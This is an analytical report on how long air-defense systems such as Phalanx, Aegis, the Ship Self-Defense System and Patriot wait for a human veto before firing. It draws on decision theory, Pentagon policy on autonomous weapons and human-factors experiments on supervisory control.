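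Those error rates are close to the 4-of-6 rule's, but the sequential test needs fewer looks. It takes an average of 3.7 for a real track and 2.5 for a spurious one, compared with 4.4 and 3.3 for the 4-of-6 rule, even if the software stops as soon as the result is certain. In 1948, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer looks on average, whether the track is real or spurious.

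| Rule | Real tracks confirmed | Spurious tracks confirmed | Average looks to confirm a real track | Chance a confirmed track is real, if spurious candidates outnumber real ones 999 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.86% | 3.3 | 10% |
| 3 of 4 | 94.8% | 0.37% | 3.2 | 20% |
| 4 of 6 | 98.4% | 0.13% | 4.4 | 44% |
| 2 of 2, then 2 of 3 | 78.7% | 0.03% | 4.2 | 74% |
| Sequential test | 98.8% | 0.14% | 3.7 | 42% |

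The fourth rule, which Orguner uses as an illustration, keeps out noise best but loses a fifth of real tracks on the first try. The radar would probably pick those objects up again, so the usual result is a delay rather than a permanent miss.

When errors are independent, a few extra looks can make up for very poor starting odds. If there are 999 spurious candidates for each real one, instead of equal numbers, the crew needs a little more than three extra net hits to reach the same confidence. A real track gains 0.8 net hits per look on average, so this takes about four more looks. A radar that looks once a second would have time for them even against the supersonic missile, if the crew gave up the second shot.

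However, the sequential test has no fixed end. In this example, about 6 percent of real tracks would still be undecided after six looks, with the missile still approaching. In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu worked out the best policy for deciding before a deadline, with penalties for each unit of delay, for a wrong answer and for missing the deadline. The best policy is to require less evidence as the deadline approaches, until the two limits meet and waiting any longer is a mistake. For a large class of cases, this also holds when the deadline is uncertain, as it is for a crew that doesn't know the missile's exact speed.

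Their result needs two adjustments for air defense. They treat both wrong answers as equally bad, so at the deadline their decision-maker picks the more likely answer. A crew should instead consider both how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do. They also assume that missing the deadline is at least half as bad as a wrong answer, but in semi-automatic mode, missing it does no harm if the track was false.

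### Errors that survive every look

All these figures assume that a spurious track has an independent 90 percent chance of failing at each look, which isn't true of steady interference. If one spurious candidate in a hundred comes from a source that produces hits as reliably as a real object, the 3-of-4 rule confirms 1.3 percent of spurious candidates instead of 0.37 percent. Switching to 4-of-6 lowers this only to 1.1 percent, and further looks can't bring it below 1 percent.

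If spurious candidates again outnumber real ones 999 to 1, there are about ten interference tracks for every real object. A track confirmed by the 3-of-4 rule has a 6.7 percent chance of being real, and one confirmed by the 4-of-6 rule has an 8.2 percent chance. With unlimited looks by the same radar, the chance rises toward a limit of 9.1 percent.

A second radar that the interference doesn't reach can be much better at telling real objects from false tracks. If it gives a hit with probability 0.9 for a real object and 0.1 for an interference track, one hit raises the chance that the track is real from 9 percent to 47 percent, and a second hit raises it to 89 percent. Two looks from this radar help more than any number from the first. An enemy who feeds false echoes to both radars can remove this advantage.

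A wrong setting causes the same problem. A wrong IFF code or an incorrectly entered radar position will produce the same error at every look until someone finds it. Comparing the track with data from another unit may reveal the mistake, unless both units have the same wrong setting.

The sequential test doesn't help identify a misclassified aircraft, because it only tests whether there is a target. Orguner's version compares two explanations, that all the echoes are false alarms or that they come from one new target, and a returning fighter is a target. If a fighter and a missile would each give an echo with probability 0.9, a hit by itself doesn't help the crew tell them apart, because it multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9, or one.

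IFF can provide the missing evidence, but its failures also often repeat from one query to the next. Suppose that one friendly aircraft in five fails to answer and that hostile aircraft never answer. One unanswered query then multiplies the odds that the aircraft is hostile by five. If the friendly failures come from dead transponders and wrong codes, a second unanswered query adds almost nothing, because the same friendly aircraft would fail to answer again. A crew that treats three unanswered queries as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 125 instead of about five.

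The crew should choose its next check by what the check could change and how long it takes. *On Cost-Aware Designs for Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2025) describes this as choosing the observations that offer the most expected information per unit of expected cost. A fifteen-second radio call to headquarters may help more than fifteen more looks if the crew is unsure whose aircraft it is, but the looks are probably better if the crew is unsure whether anything is there.

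The same work examines when to give up on a check that is taking too long. One result covers waiting times that follow a Pareto distribution, in which most answers come quickly and a few take very long. If the fastest answer takes 2 seconds and the average is 6 (a Pareto exponent of 1.5), giving up and asking again saves time on average only if the cutoff is later than 3 seconds. An earlier cutoff discards too many answers that were about to arrive. A cutoff of 4 seconds, the limit in Patriot's 1987 software for a battery's IFF check, would cut the average to about 4.9 seconds, but only if the second request is as likely as the first to get a quick answer.

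### When to stop waiting

A crew should wait another second if the delay is expected to prevent more harm from wrong shots than it causes through lost interceptions. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick, 1949) studies the general problem, in which someone can, at each stage, either act or accept some loss to get more information.

Let q be the probability that the track is false, W the harm of firing at a false track and L the harm if a real threat gets through. Let r be the chance that the next second exposes the track if it is false, and let s be the amount by which that second lowers the chance of stopping the threat if it is real. The crew should wait while

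q × r × W > (1 − q) × s × L

If the extra information could also lead the crew to reject a real threat by mistake, that risk belongs in s.

Applying the rule one second at a time can end a wait too early. If headquarters needs twenty seconds to answer, the crew learns nothing in the first nineteen, so a crew that looked only one second ahead would never ask. The crew has to weigh the full twenty-second delay against what the answer may reveal.

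Waiting also raises the risk in steps, because the crew loses whole shots. In the supersonic example, with each shot 80 percent likely to succeed, waiting up to 4 seconds does no harm unless the crew has misjudged the timing. After that, the crew loses the second shot, and the chance that the missile gets through rises from 4 percent to 20 percent. It stays there until about 17 seconds.

Suppose that waiting from 4 seconds to just before 17 would expose half of all false tracks and wouldn't lead the crew to reject any real ones. The crew has three choices, with these expected harms:

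| Choice | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Fire by 4 seconds, with time for two shots | qW + 0.04(1 − q)L |
| Wait, then fire once unless the check exposes the track | 0.5qW + 0.20(1 − q)L |
| Don't fire | (1 − q)L |

The long wait is the best choice only when W/L is between 0.32(1 − q)/q and 1.6(1 − q)/q, a fivefold range. Below that range, firing early is better because the check isn't worth a lost shot. Above it, the crew shouldn't fire even if the check finds nothing wrong, so the system should keep holding when the window ends.

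### Peace, crisis and war

The right length of wait changes with the political situation because the inputs change. The next table uses the same missile and check, and assumes a 3-of-4 rule has already confirmed the track. The numbers of spurious candidates are invented, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact values.

| | Peace | Crisis | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious candidates for each real one | 999 | 99 | 1 |
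| Chance that a confirmed track is false | 80% | 28% | 0.4% |
| Fire early if W/L is below | 0.08 | 0.8 | 82 |
| Wait, then fire, if W/L is between | 0.08 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 4 | 82 and 410 |
| Don't fire if W/L is above | 0.4 | 4 | 410 |

If a wrong shot and a missed missile would do equal harm, W/L is 1. The crew should then hold fire in peacetime unless it gets better evidence, wait and then fire in a crisis, and fire early in a war.

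The harms change as well. In peacetime, the sky is full of airliners, so W is large. During a raid, a crew that spends ten seconds on one track may lose the time it needs for the next, so each second of waiting does more harm. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) proves, for continuously changing signals, that a higher penalty for observation leads to an earlier decision and a narrower range of doubt in which it is worth continuing to observe. Patriot's three sets of identification weights already allowed for such changes in 1987.

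The delay is hardest to set in advance for a crisis. A wrong shot could start the war that both sides still hope to avoid, while a missed first strike could cripple the defender. W and L are therefore both large, and the best choice depends on their ratio, which people will dispute.

War may reduce the number of spurious tracks for each real missile, but it also puts many more friendly aircraft in the air, some with damaged transponders. The 0.4 percent in the table includes only spurious tracks, so it greatly understates the chance that a lone track on a friendly return route is false. A commander who shortens every wait at the start of a war would treat that track like one of forty missiles in a raid.

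The two kinds of false track also differ in how much harm a shot does. A shot at a spurious track usually wastes an interceptor, though the interceptor may home in on a real aircraft nearby, as happened in 2003 after interference had probably created a false missile track for Patriot. A shot at a misclassified aircraft is aimed at people. Extra radar looks mostly help to reject spurious tracks. A crew that spends the whole window on extra looks may avoid wasting many interceptors and still shoot down a friendly jet.

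### When the costs and probabilities are unknown

A serious objection to the rule is that nobody knows q, r, W or L well. *Run-Time Monitors Design for Adaptive Radar Systems* (2023) points out that a working radar doesn't know where the true targets are, so it can only estimate its false-positive rate from its own data. Its method gives each detection a probability of being true based on how smoothly it fits the track, then combines these into an estimate for the whole track. This should work fairly well for random noise, but steady interference that moves smoothly would get a high probability for the same reason that the tracker accepted it. The harms are even harder to estimate, since they include the chance that a foreign government goes to war over an airliner.

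When the probabilities are unknown, a crew can choose the option whose worst case is least bad. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) sets out this approach, called minimax, alongside the Bayesian one, which minimizes average harm. In the supersonic example, a crew following minimax would fire early if W/L is below 0.2, wait and then fire if it is between 0.2 and 2, and not fire if it is above 2. The crew doesn't need to know q, but the answer is therefore the same in peacetime as during a missile raid, which leaves out the most useful thing the crew does know. In the war column above, at a ratio of 3, the crew would not fire at a track that is 99.6 percent likely to be a real missile.

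Some decisions don't require an estimate of harm. If the crew doubts an aircraft's allegiance and can only check it with more looks by the same radar, r is close to zero, so waiting isn't worth a lost shot whatever W and L are. If the crew can complete a useful check before losing the first shot, s is close to zero and they should make the check.

In other cases, a rough estimate of W/L may be enough. If a planner estimates that the ratio in a crisis is about 0.1, the estimate can be wrong by a factor of three and the crew should still fire early. If the estimate is about 20, holding fire would still be best with the same error. But if it is about 3, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 9, and the planner couldn't tell whether the system should fire or keep holding when the window ends.

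## Where do existing systems put the wait, and what happens when it runs out?

Crews usually choose a firing mode before any track appears, and that mode determines what happens to every track that nobody has time to judge. Four American systems, Phalanx, the Ship Self-Defense System, Aegis and Patriot, divide the decision differently between people and computers. The 1987 Patriot handbook gives a veto countdown in seconds. The public description of Phalanx shows that a person can intervene but gives no fixed time for doing so.

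### Phalanx

*Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a chapter from an undated training manual, describes two main modes for Phalanx, the gun that stopped the missile near USS Gravely. In automatic mode, the computer determines whether a target is a threat, fires at it and checks whether it was destroyed. An operator can break off the engagement with a manual override. In manual mode, the computer stops at a "recommend fire" indication, and the operator fires the gun. Operators work from a local panel or one in the combat information center, where the crew follows the battle.

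The chapter mentions no timer in either mode, so the time for a veto depends on the missile. An upgraded Phalanx opens fire about 18 seconds after it ranks a subsonic missile as a threat, and 6.5 seconds after it ranks a supersonic one. The operator has less time than that to veto the first round, because noticing the target, doubting it and reaching the control also take time.

An override after the gun opens fire still saves ammunition. General Dynamics' brochure *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024) gives a top rate of 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, and a magazine of 1,550. At that rate, an operator who needs two seconds to stop a burst at a false target has used 150 rounds, almost a tenth of the magazine. If the target is a friendly aircraft, the gun has already fired those 150 rounds at it.

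In manual mode, hesitation endangers the ship. Suppose "recommend fire" appears when the missile is 3,600 meters away and the operator takes 5 seconds to fire. A subsonic missile is then 2,100 meters from the ship, which leaves the gun some time to hit it, but a supersonic missile has already arrived. Manual mode therefore gives the operator time to decide whether to fire at the slower missile, but it may be no defense against the faster one.

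General Dynamics, which builds the gun, advertises Phalanx as the only weapon of its kind in service that can carry out the whole sequence autonomously, from searching for a target to checking whether it was destroyed. The claim is about what the system can do, and captains may still run it in manual mode.

### The Ship Self-Defense System

Phalanx defends a ship on its own, while the Ship Self-Defense System coordinates several weapons. Its software and computer hardware connect the radars, IFF, missiles, guns, jammers and decoys on American ships without Aegis, along with receivers that pick up other radars' signals. According to the *Close-In Weapon System Radar* chapter, the system combines all these detections into composite tracks and ranks the threats. It has therefore done some of the comparison between sensors before anyone has to decide whether to fire.

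Crews can use the system as an adviser, in which case it displays "recommend engage" and a person decides whether to give the order. In automatic mode, it fires weapons, jams the threat, launches decoys or combines these. According to the chapter, a ship has less than a minute to engage an anti-ship missile after first detecting it. The chapter describes no countdown for the recommendation and no procedure for stopping an automatic response.

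If nobody answers the recommendation, the system holds fire. But Phalanx may still shoot at the same target if the crew has left the gun in its own automatic mode. A captain who wants a person to approve every shot has to check the settings on both the system and the gun.

Because the system controls decoys as well as weapons, a ship could also respond to a doubtful track without shooting at it. Decoys and jamming are much less dangerous to a friendly aircraft than a missile. If the ship launched decoys at once and held its missiles for a few more seconds, a false alarm would use up some decoys and reveal the ship's position, but it wouldn't kill anyone. This would make the wait less risky, but the interceptor's latest launch time would still apply because a decoy may fail.

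### Aegis

Aegis is the combat system on American destroyers and cruisers. Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes its controls in his book *Army of None* (2018). The crew writes rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, in advance. They specify which tracks the system may engage and how much of each engagement the computer carries out. In the most automatic setting, the ship fires at tracks that fit the rules without waiting for further approval.

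A separate fire-inhibit switch prevents the ship's weapons from firing, whatever the software orders, unless someone has inserted a key and turned it. With the key turned and the most automatic setting active, the system fires by default at any track that fits its criteria.

Preset rules let the crew make most of the judgments in advance, when they have hours to think instead of seconds. For example, a captain could let the ship fire automatically at fast, low tracks coming from the open sea but require approval for slower ones near an airway. But the computer applies only the conditions that the crew thought of. If a friendly aircraft or a false track meets all the conditions for automatic fire, the ship will fire unless someone notices the mistake in the seconds that remain. Closing the switch would stop that shot, but it would also stop any shot at a real missile arriving at the same moment.

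### Patriot

Patriot has two modes, which differ in how many people have to act. In automatic mode, according to the U.S. Army's 1987 handbook, the computer works from a queue of the most threatening targets it may engage. If it can't engage the first target immediately, it may go to the next. An operator concentrating on a doubtful track at the top of the queue could therefore miss a launch at one below it.

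Under the handbook, two operators divide the work at separate consoles in the battery's control cabin. One starts and monitors engagements. The other can concentrate on finding reasons not to fire, because their job is to make sure that the battery doesn't engage friendly aircraft.

In semi-automatic mode, the crew has to order each shot. If the order comes from battalion headquarters, someone there presses a button to alert the battery. The battery's operator acknowledges the alert, which selects the target, and then presses another button to engage it.

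In the 1987 design, each launcher also has its own key-type switch, which transfers control from the launcher's crew to the cabin. After turning it, the crew has one minute to get at least 90 meters away. The key that soldiers turned at Al Udeid probably served the same purpose. Such a switch would make a poor hold-fire control during an attack, since clearing the area could take half of the 120 seconds the crews expected to have.

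Putting the launchers in standby is a faster way to hold fire. Hawley explains that the battery can stay in automatic mode but will not fire until at least one launcher returns to ready. This changes the default from firing to holding, while the cabin still shows automatic mode. Patriot units tried this in combat in 2003.

A Patriot crew can also use the interceptor's flight time to decide whether to abort the intercept. At about 1.4 km per second, a PAC-3 takes 7 seconds to reach a target 10 km away and 14 seconds to reach one 20 km away. A crew that would otherwise wait 10 seconds before firing can fire immediately and spend those 10 seconds checking the track for a reason to abort, so the defense is not delayed if the track is real.

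Stopping an engagement after launch works only if evidence that the target isn't hostile arrives while the missile is in flight and someone is still looking for it. Launching can make the crew more confident that the target was hostile, because they have acted on that belief. After one of the 2003 shootdowns, an Army board blamed an officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight.

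The handbook describes a cruder way to stop missiles in flight, in which the operator switches off the radar's transmissions. This destroys any missiles in the air, but the battery can no longer search for, track or query aircraft. It might save a friendly aircraft when nothing else is coming, though during a raid it would also end every other engagement.

| System and setting | Who can stop the shot | Until when | If nobody acts |
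|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic | Operator, with the override | The end of the burst, except for rounds already fired | Fires |
| Phalanx, manual | Operator, by not firing | The moment the operator fires | Holds |
| Ship Self-Defense System, automatic | The training chapter names nobody | No limit given | Fires |
| Ship Self-Defense System, recommending | Operator, by not giving the order | The order to engage | Holds |
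| Aegis, most automatic setting | Crew, for example with the fire-inhibit switch | Launch, in the case of the switch | Fires if the track fits the rules and the switch is open |
| Patriot, automatic | Battery crew | Intercept, by aborting the missile | Fires |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Battery crew, by not engaging or by aborting | Intercept | Holds |
| Patriot, automatic with all launchers in standby | Crew, by leaving the launchers in standby | Return to ready; after that, as in automatic mode | Holds |

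### The case for firing

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that his company had adapted the engagement logic for Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear ballistic missiles. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space, where there are no airliners, so a wrong shot would have done far less harm than a missed warhead. It therefore made sense for the system to fire if nobody intervened.

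That reasoning doesn't transfer easily to Patriot, which operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft and clutter. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use automatic mode. The Army came to rely on the mode after crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991. Defending against those missiles involved some of the conditions that Safeguard's designers had assumed, but friendly aircraft were still sharing the airspace.

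Large raids are a good reason to fire by default. Prengaman and colleagues use a figure of 15 seconds per decision, which lets one person judge eight tracks in 120 seconds. If twelve missiles arrive together, a system that needs approval for each will not fire at four of them, even if the operator makes no mistakes. Hawley, who criticizes how the Army used automatic mode, accepts that attacks by many ballistic missiles require a high level of automation. He warns that operators who supervise the system too closely could be overwhelmed.

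A surprise attack creates the same problem with fewer missiles. A crew still working out whether an attack has begun may not approve the first shot before the latest launch time. Firing by default protects the ship or base during those seconds if the crew selected automatic mode before it knew about the attack.

Lost communications are a weaker argument for firing by default than they seem, because a battery cut off from headquarters may still have other sources of information. In the 1987 Patriot design, batteries that lost contact with battalion headquarters through jamming, movement or destruction could still exchange tracks with one another, compare positions and avoid assigning several batteries to one target. They lost the wider picture, including whatever headquarters knew about friendly flights. A battery cut off this way might reasonably fire by default at ballistic missiles and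 still hold fire on aircraft.

### The case for holding

The longer a system stays in automatic mode, the more chances it has to fire at a false target. Suppose a false track convincing enough to fire at appears once every 1,000 hours. A ship that stays in automatic mode for six months, about 4,400 hours, would fire at four or five false targets unless someone vetoed the shots. If the crew used automatic mode only during 40 hours of high alert, the expected number would fall to 0.04, but a real attack might come during the other 4,360 hours, when automatic mode was off.

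Holding is therefore the better default where attacks are rare, airliners are common, and the crew can expect some warning before it has to switch. It is a worse choice for a ship within range of an enemy that can launch without warning. The false-track rate in this example is invented, so a commander would need the rate for the actual radar and location before choosing how long to leave the system in automatic mode.

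A simple timer also treats an operator's silence the same way whether someone checked the track and found nothing wrong or nobody was looking. The silence is evidence that the track is real only if someone checked it.

Whether someone has checked the track can change the correct default. In the earlier crisis example, 28 percent of confirmed tracks are false, a check exposes half of the false ones, and a single shot stops 80 percent of real threats. If someone has checked and found no mistake, firing is better unless a wrong shot would do more than about 4 times as much harm as a missed threat. If nobody has checked, the limit is about 2. At a ratio of 3, the system should fire after a check that found no mistake but hold if nobody has checked.

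Designers could address this by requiring the operator to acknowledge each track before the system can fire at the end of the countdown. Acknowledging a track would only confirm that someone was watching, not approve the engagement. This would be too slow for a large raid, but it could keep the system from treating an unattended console as consent when a single doubtful track appears during a quiet period.

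A failed link can itself be evidence that a track is real. If links fail five times as often during attacks as at other times, a failure just as the track appears makes the odds that it is real five times higher. In the same crisis example, this raises the limit for firing without a check from about 2 to about 10. But ordinary faults and bad weather also break links, so a designer would need good records of past failures before using this rule. An enemy who learned of the rule could also jam the link to make a false track look more convincing.

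### Defaults that depend on the track

A battery often doesn't need a single default for all targets. Hawley mentions that Patriot units in 2003 were in a ballistic-missile automatic mode, which suggests that a battery could let the system fire at ballistic missiles while keeping aircraft under closer control. An aircraft often leaves time for a radio call, while a ballistic missile may not. But the default depends on how the system labels the track, so an aircraft mislabelled as a ballistic missile gets the ballistic missile's default.

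A system can also divide tracks by direction. In the 1987 design, battalion headquarters entered weapons-control areas and defended places into the system, and each battery's radar faced the greatest expected threat. A coastal battery could fire by default at tracks from the open sea and hold fire on those in an airway. This would protect airliners that stayed on their routes but do little for friendly strike aircraft, which often return from the same direction as an enemy's missiles.

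Boundaries also have to be in the right place. The 1987 handbook calls for extreme care with the radar's position and alignment data, which crews write on worksheets and carry to the control cabin. If the radar's bearing is wrong by one degree, an aircraft 60 km away will appear about a kilometer to one side of its true position. That may be enough to make it appear outside a safe corridor and change the system's default from holding to firing.

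Commanders can instead vary the default with the alert state. A ship might default to holding fire during routine patrols and to firing after an intelligence warning of a launch. Someone then has to change the setting in time and remember to change it back. If the high-alert rules stay in place for a month after the danger has passed, friendly aircraft face a month of extra risk.

A person could also approve the response to a raid once and let the computer handle the individual tracks. Hawley describes Safeguard similarly, saying that the computer mostly ran the battle once it had approval to begin. One approval takes far less time than twelve and lets the crew concentrate on whether an attack is really under way. To avoid covering a returning fighter, the approval could exclude single tracks, aircraft-like tracks and anything that appears after the main group. But those exclusions would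 also give an enemy some idea of how to get a missile past the automatic defense.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy on such systems is set out in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which was first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The primer explains that the directive's categories rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. Under the 2023 definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator supervises it. Phalanx meets this definition in automatic mode, but not when a person must fire it.

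The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That requirement sets no minimum time for a veto. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new edition dropped the word "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon, but the directive still defines an operator as a person.

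The Department of Defense policy in force before the 2023 revision allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to select and engage targets, other than people, in local defense of a crewed base or vehicle against a saturation attack or one that left little time. It thus accepted firing by default where a crew was present to supervise. For semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, the policy required a hold if communications failed, so the weapon could not choose a target that an operator had not already selected.

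Neither rule ensures that the supervisor has time to act. Hawley wrote in 2017 that automated air defenses had operated for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials often considered it met if someone was sitting at the controls, a standard a system could meet even if that person had only half a second to object.

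The directive is due for revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, dates the order to 5 June 2026 and notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. That made the deadline 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued that people were confusing operator-supervised weapons with semi-autonomous ones. There appears to be no public report of a new edition by early October, though the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it.

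The confusion matters for hold-fire windows because those two categories have opposite defaults. A semi-autonomous system waits for a person to select the target, while an operator-supervised one can fire unless a person stops it. If a buyer or commander mixes them up, a crew may think the system is waiting for approval to engage a track when it is about to fire.

In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new edition would prevent friendly fire and whether 90 days was enough time to study the risks. One useful answer would be to require each program to document who can stop a shot, until when, and what the system does if nobody acts. The public description of the Ship Self-Defense System's automatic mode covers only what the system does if nobody acts.

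Other Pentagon guidance is moving toward supervision instead of approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting publication approved in April 2026 that foresees AI systems starting actions while people monitor them. It says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may be true of its AI software, but its older air defenses already select and strike targets autonomously in their automatic modes. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, naming Aegis and Phalanx as examples of decades of work on autonomy.

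### The UN talks

International rules on autonomous weapons are still in draft. In September 2026, the Ukrainian news agency UNN relayed a *Washington Post* account of the UN negotiations. According to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026), the American and Russian delegations secured the removal of requirements that a person verify a military target identified by AI before a strike and that systems operate "predictably" and "reliably".

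Read literally, the verification rule could have prohibited automatic mode in air defense, because the system would have had to hold fire until a person had checked the target. Governments might have argued that the rule covered strikes on people and places but not the interception of incoming missiles, or that a radar's older software did not count as AI. Without such an exception, a ship's crew would have had to verify a supersonic missile in the few seconds before it was too late to launch an interceptor, or accept the hit.

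UNN's account mentions no minimum time for the verification. If the rule has none, an operator could comply by approving every target within a second. A fixed minimum would not solve the problem by itself, because ten seconds is far too long for a Phalanx facing a supersonic missile and may be too short for a Patriot battery to find out whose aircraft it is tracking.

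## Can a person make use of a window of seconds?

To stop an automatic launch, an operator has to notice the track, work out what may be wrong with it, decide to reject it and reach the control. All four steps have to fit within a ten-second countdown, which runs even if the operator is looking at the wrong part of the screen.

### Four steps to a veto

Suppose an operator watches several displays and looks back at the countdown every 10 seconds. After seeing it, they need 8 seconds to understand the track, decide and press the button. If the countdown can begin at any point between two looks, then

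chance of finishing in time = (w − c)/g

where w is the length of the window, c is the time from noticing to acting and g is the gap between looks. A result below 0 means no chance, and one above 1 means certainty. An 8-second window is useless to this operator. A 10-second window gives a 20 percent chance and a 13-second window 50 percent, while 18 seconds is always enough. An alarm that made the operator look within a second would reduce those 18 seconds to 9. If two doubtful tracks appear together, checking both takes another 8 seconds.

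These times are invented, but experiments on supervisory control, in which a person oversees automated machines and steps in when necessary, suggest that noticing is often the slowest part. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking enemy air defenses. They measured how long the drones waited for attention and sorted the waits by cause. Operators' failure to realize that a drone needed them accounted for 63 percent of the waiting time in a quiet session and 72 percent in a busy one. Drones queuing while the operator dealt with another one accounted for 5 and 11 percent. Operators spent the rest, about a third of the time in the quiet session and a sixth in the busy one, planning and entering commands.

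The split is rough because the researchers attributed a wait to lack of awareness whenever it fitted neither of the other causes, and they didn't time understanding and deciding separately. People whose drones waited longest for this reason scored much worse (a correlation of −0.89), but part of that link comes from the scoring, since a missed target both added 30 seconds of waiting and lowered the score. If operators at a radar console lose time in the same way, a good alarm may help them more than several extra seconds of countdown.

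### The automation scale

Researchers usually describe how people and computers share a decision with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in the 1970s. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in 2000. Mitchell and colleagues reproduce it in a form close to this:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
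| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

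Level 5, which researchers call management by consent, matches Patriot's semi-automatic mode. Level 6, management by exception, matches a veto countdown. Mitchell and colleagues place Patriot's highly automated modes at this level. The scale sets no minimum time for level 6, but if the window is too short for the operator to finish the four steps, the system works at level 7 in practice, because the operator learns about the shot but can't prevent it.

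Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also argued that designers should set the level of automation separately for gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer has already classified the track before the operator approves the shot. An operator who sees only that classification has no independent way to judge whether to approve or refuse the shot.

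### Approval compared with a veto

Experiments give only partial support to the natural expectation that a system that needs approval should make fewer mistakes than one that acts unless somebody objects. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had people supervise one, two or four simulated drones under manual control, with a computer that needed their approval before each action, or with one that acted unless they vetoed it. Mitchell and colleagues, who summarize the study, report that people performed best and best understood the situation when the computer needed their approval. Manual control became much worse as the number of drones rose.

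In a later study, Ruff and other colleagues compared approval and veto again, with two or four drones, and found no significant difference in performance or workload. They then varied how long people supervising four drones had to override the computer. Shorter limits raised workload and worsened performance. This is direct evidence that a veto window can be too short, but supervising drones is a different job from judging a radar track, and the result doesn't set a minimum for air defense.

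The participants also used the veto in a way the designers hadn't intended. When the computer announced what it was about to do, they usually did it themselves immediately instead of letting the countdown run. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these people either weren't evaluating the computer's recommendations properly or didn't trust them. In a hold-fire window, launching early saves time for a second shot, but if the operator does it out of habit, without a real check, it also removes the only time in which anyone could have found a mistake.

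The drone experiment by Mitchell and colleagues more closely resembled a decision to fire. Most participants were serving Air Force officers or officer trainees, and all had at least 90 to 120 minutes of training. Three people used each of four levels of automation (1, 2, 4 and 6). At the lower three levels, the operator armed and fired every weapon. At level 6 the computer did both, but up to 30 seconds beforehand it showed the target, the planned action and a countdown, and the operator could veto the action. During each session, headquarters removed some targets from the list and told the operator in a red message with a sound. Letting a drone destroy one of those targets was the kind of mistake that kills friendly forces or civilians.

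The 12 participants made eight of these mistakes, one in the quiet session and seven in the busy one. Each person had nominally two chances to make one in the quiet session and three in the busy one, so the error rates were about 4 and 19 percent, a statistically significant difference. The researchers' own test doesn't support the claim in their summary that people with the veto destroyed more wrong targets than the others. If all four levels were equally safe, differences as large as those between them would still arise by chance about 88 percent of the time. People at level 1, who had the least help from the computer, did about as badly as those with the veto, while people at levels 2 and 4 made fewer of these mistakes. Each level had only three people and nine chances in the busy session, so a single extra mistake changed the error rate by 11 percentage points.

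The mistakes at level 6 are still worrying, because those operators received a warning and then had up to 30 seconds to act on it. The screen layout may have contributed. The countdown appeared at the top right, while the message that cancelled the target was in a chat window at the bottom left. To veto the shot, the operator had to connect the two while looking after three other drones.

Approval can fail in a similar way. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while answering instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried out a sound instruction wrongly. The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially when they were short of time, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly poor at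 spotting the automation's mistakes in carrying out instructions.

Inexperience is a weak explanation for the missed errors, because the participants were airline pilots who knew this kind of automation. The errors they missed most often resemble a misclassified track. A crew may rightly agree with an order to engage ballistic missiles while the computer is applying it to a friendly aircraft. Requiring approval protects that aircraft if the operator is absent or undecided, but not if the operator approves without finding the error.

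A person with a veto also has to judge when to use it. Someone who steps in early has little evidence that anything is wrong, and someone who waits for better evidence may have no time left to act on it. Dekker and Woods explored this dilemma in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers, using a proposed system in which aircraft would choose more of their own routes and controllers would manage only the exceptions. An air-defense operator faces the same dilemma but has seconds, not minutes, to decide.

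### Automation bias and vigilance

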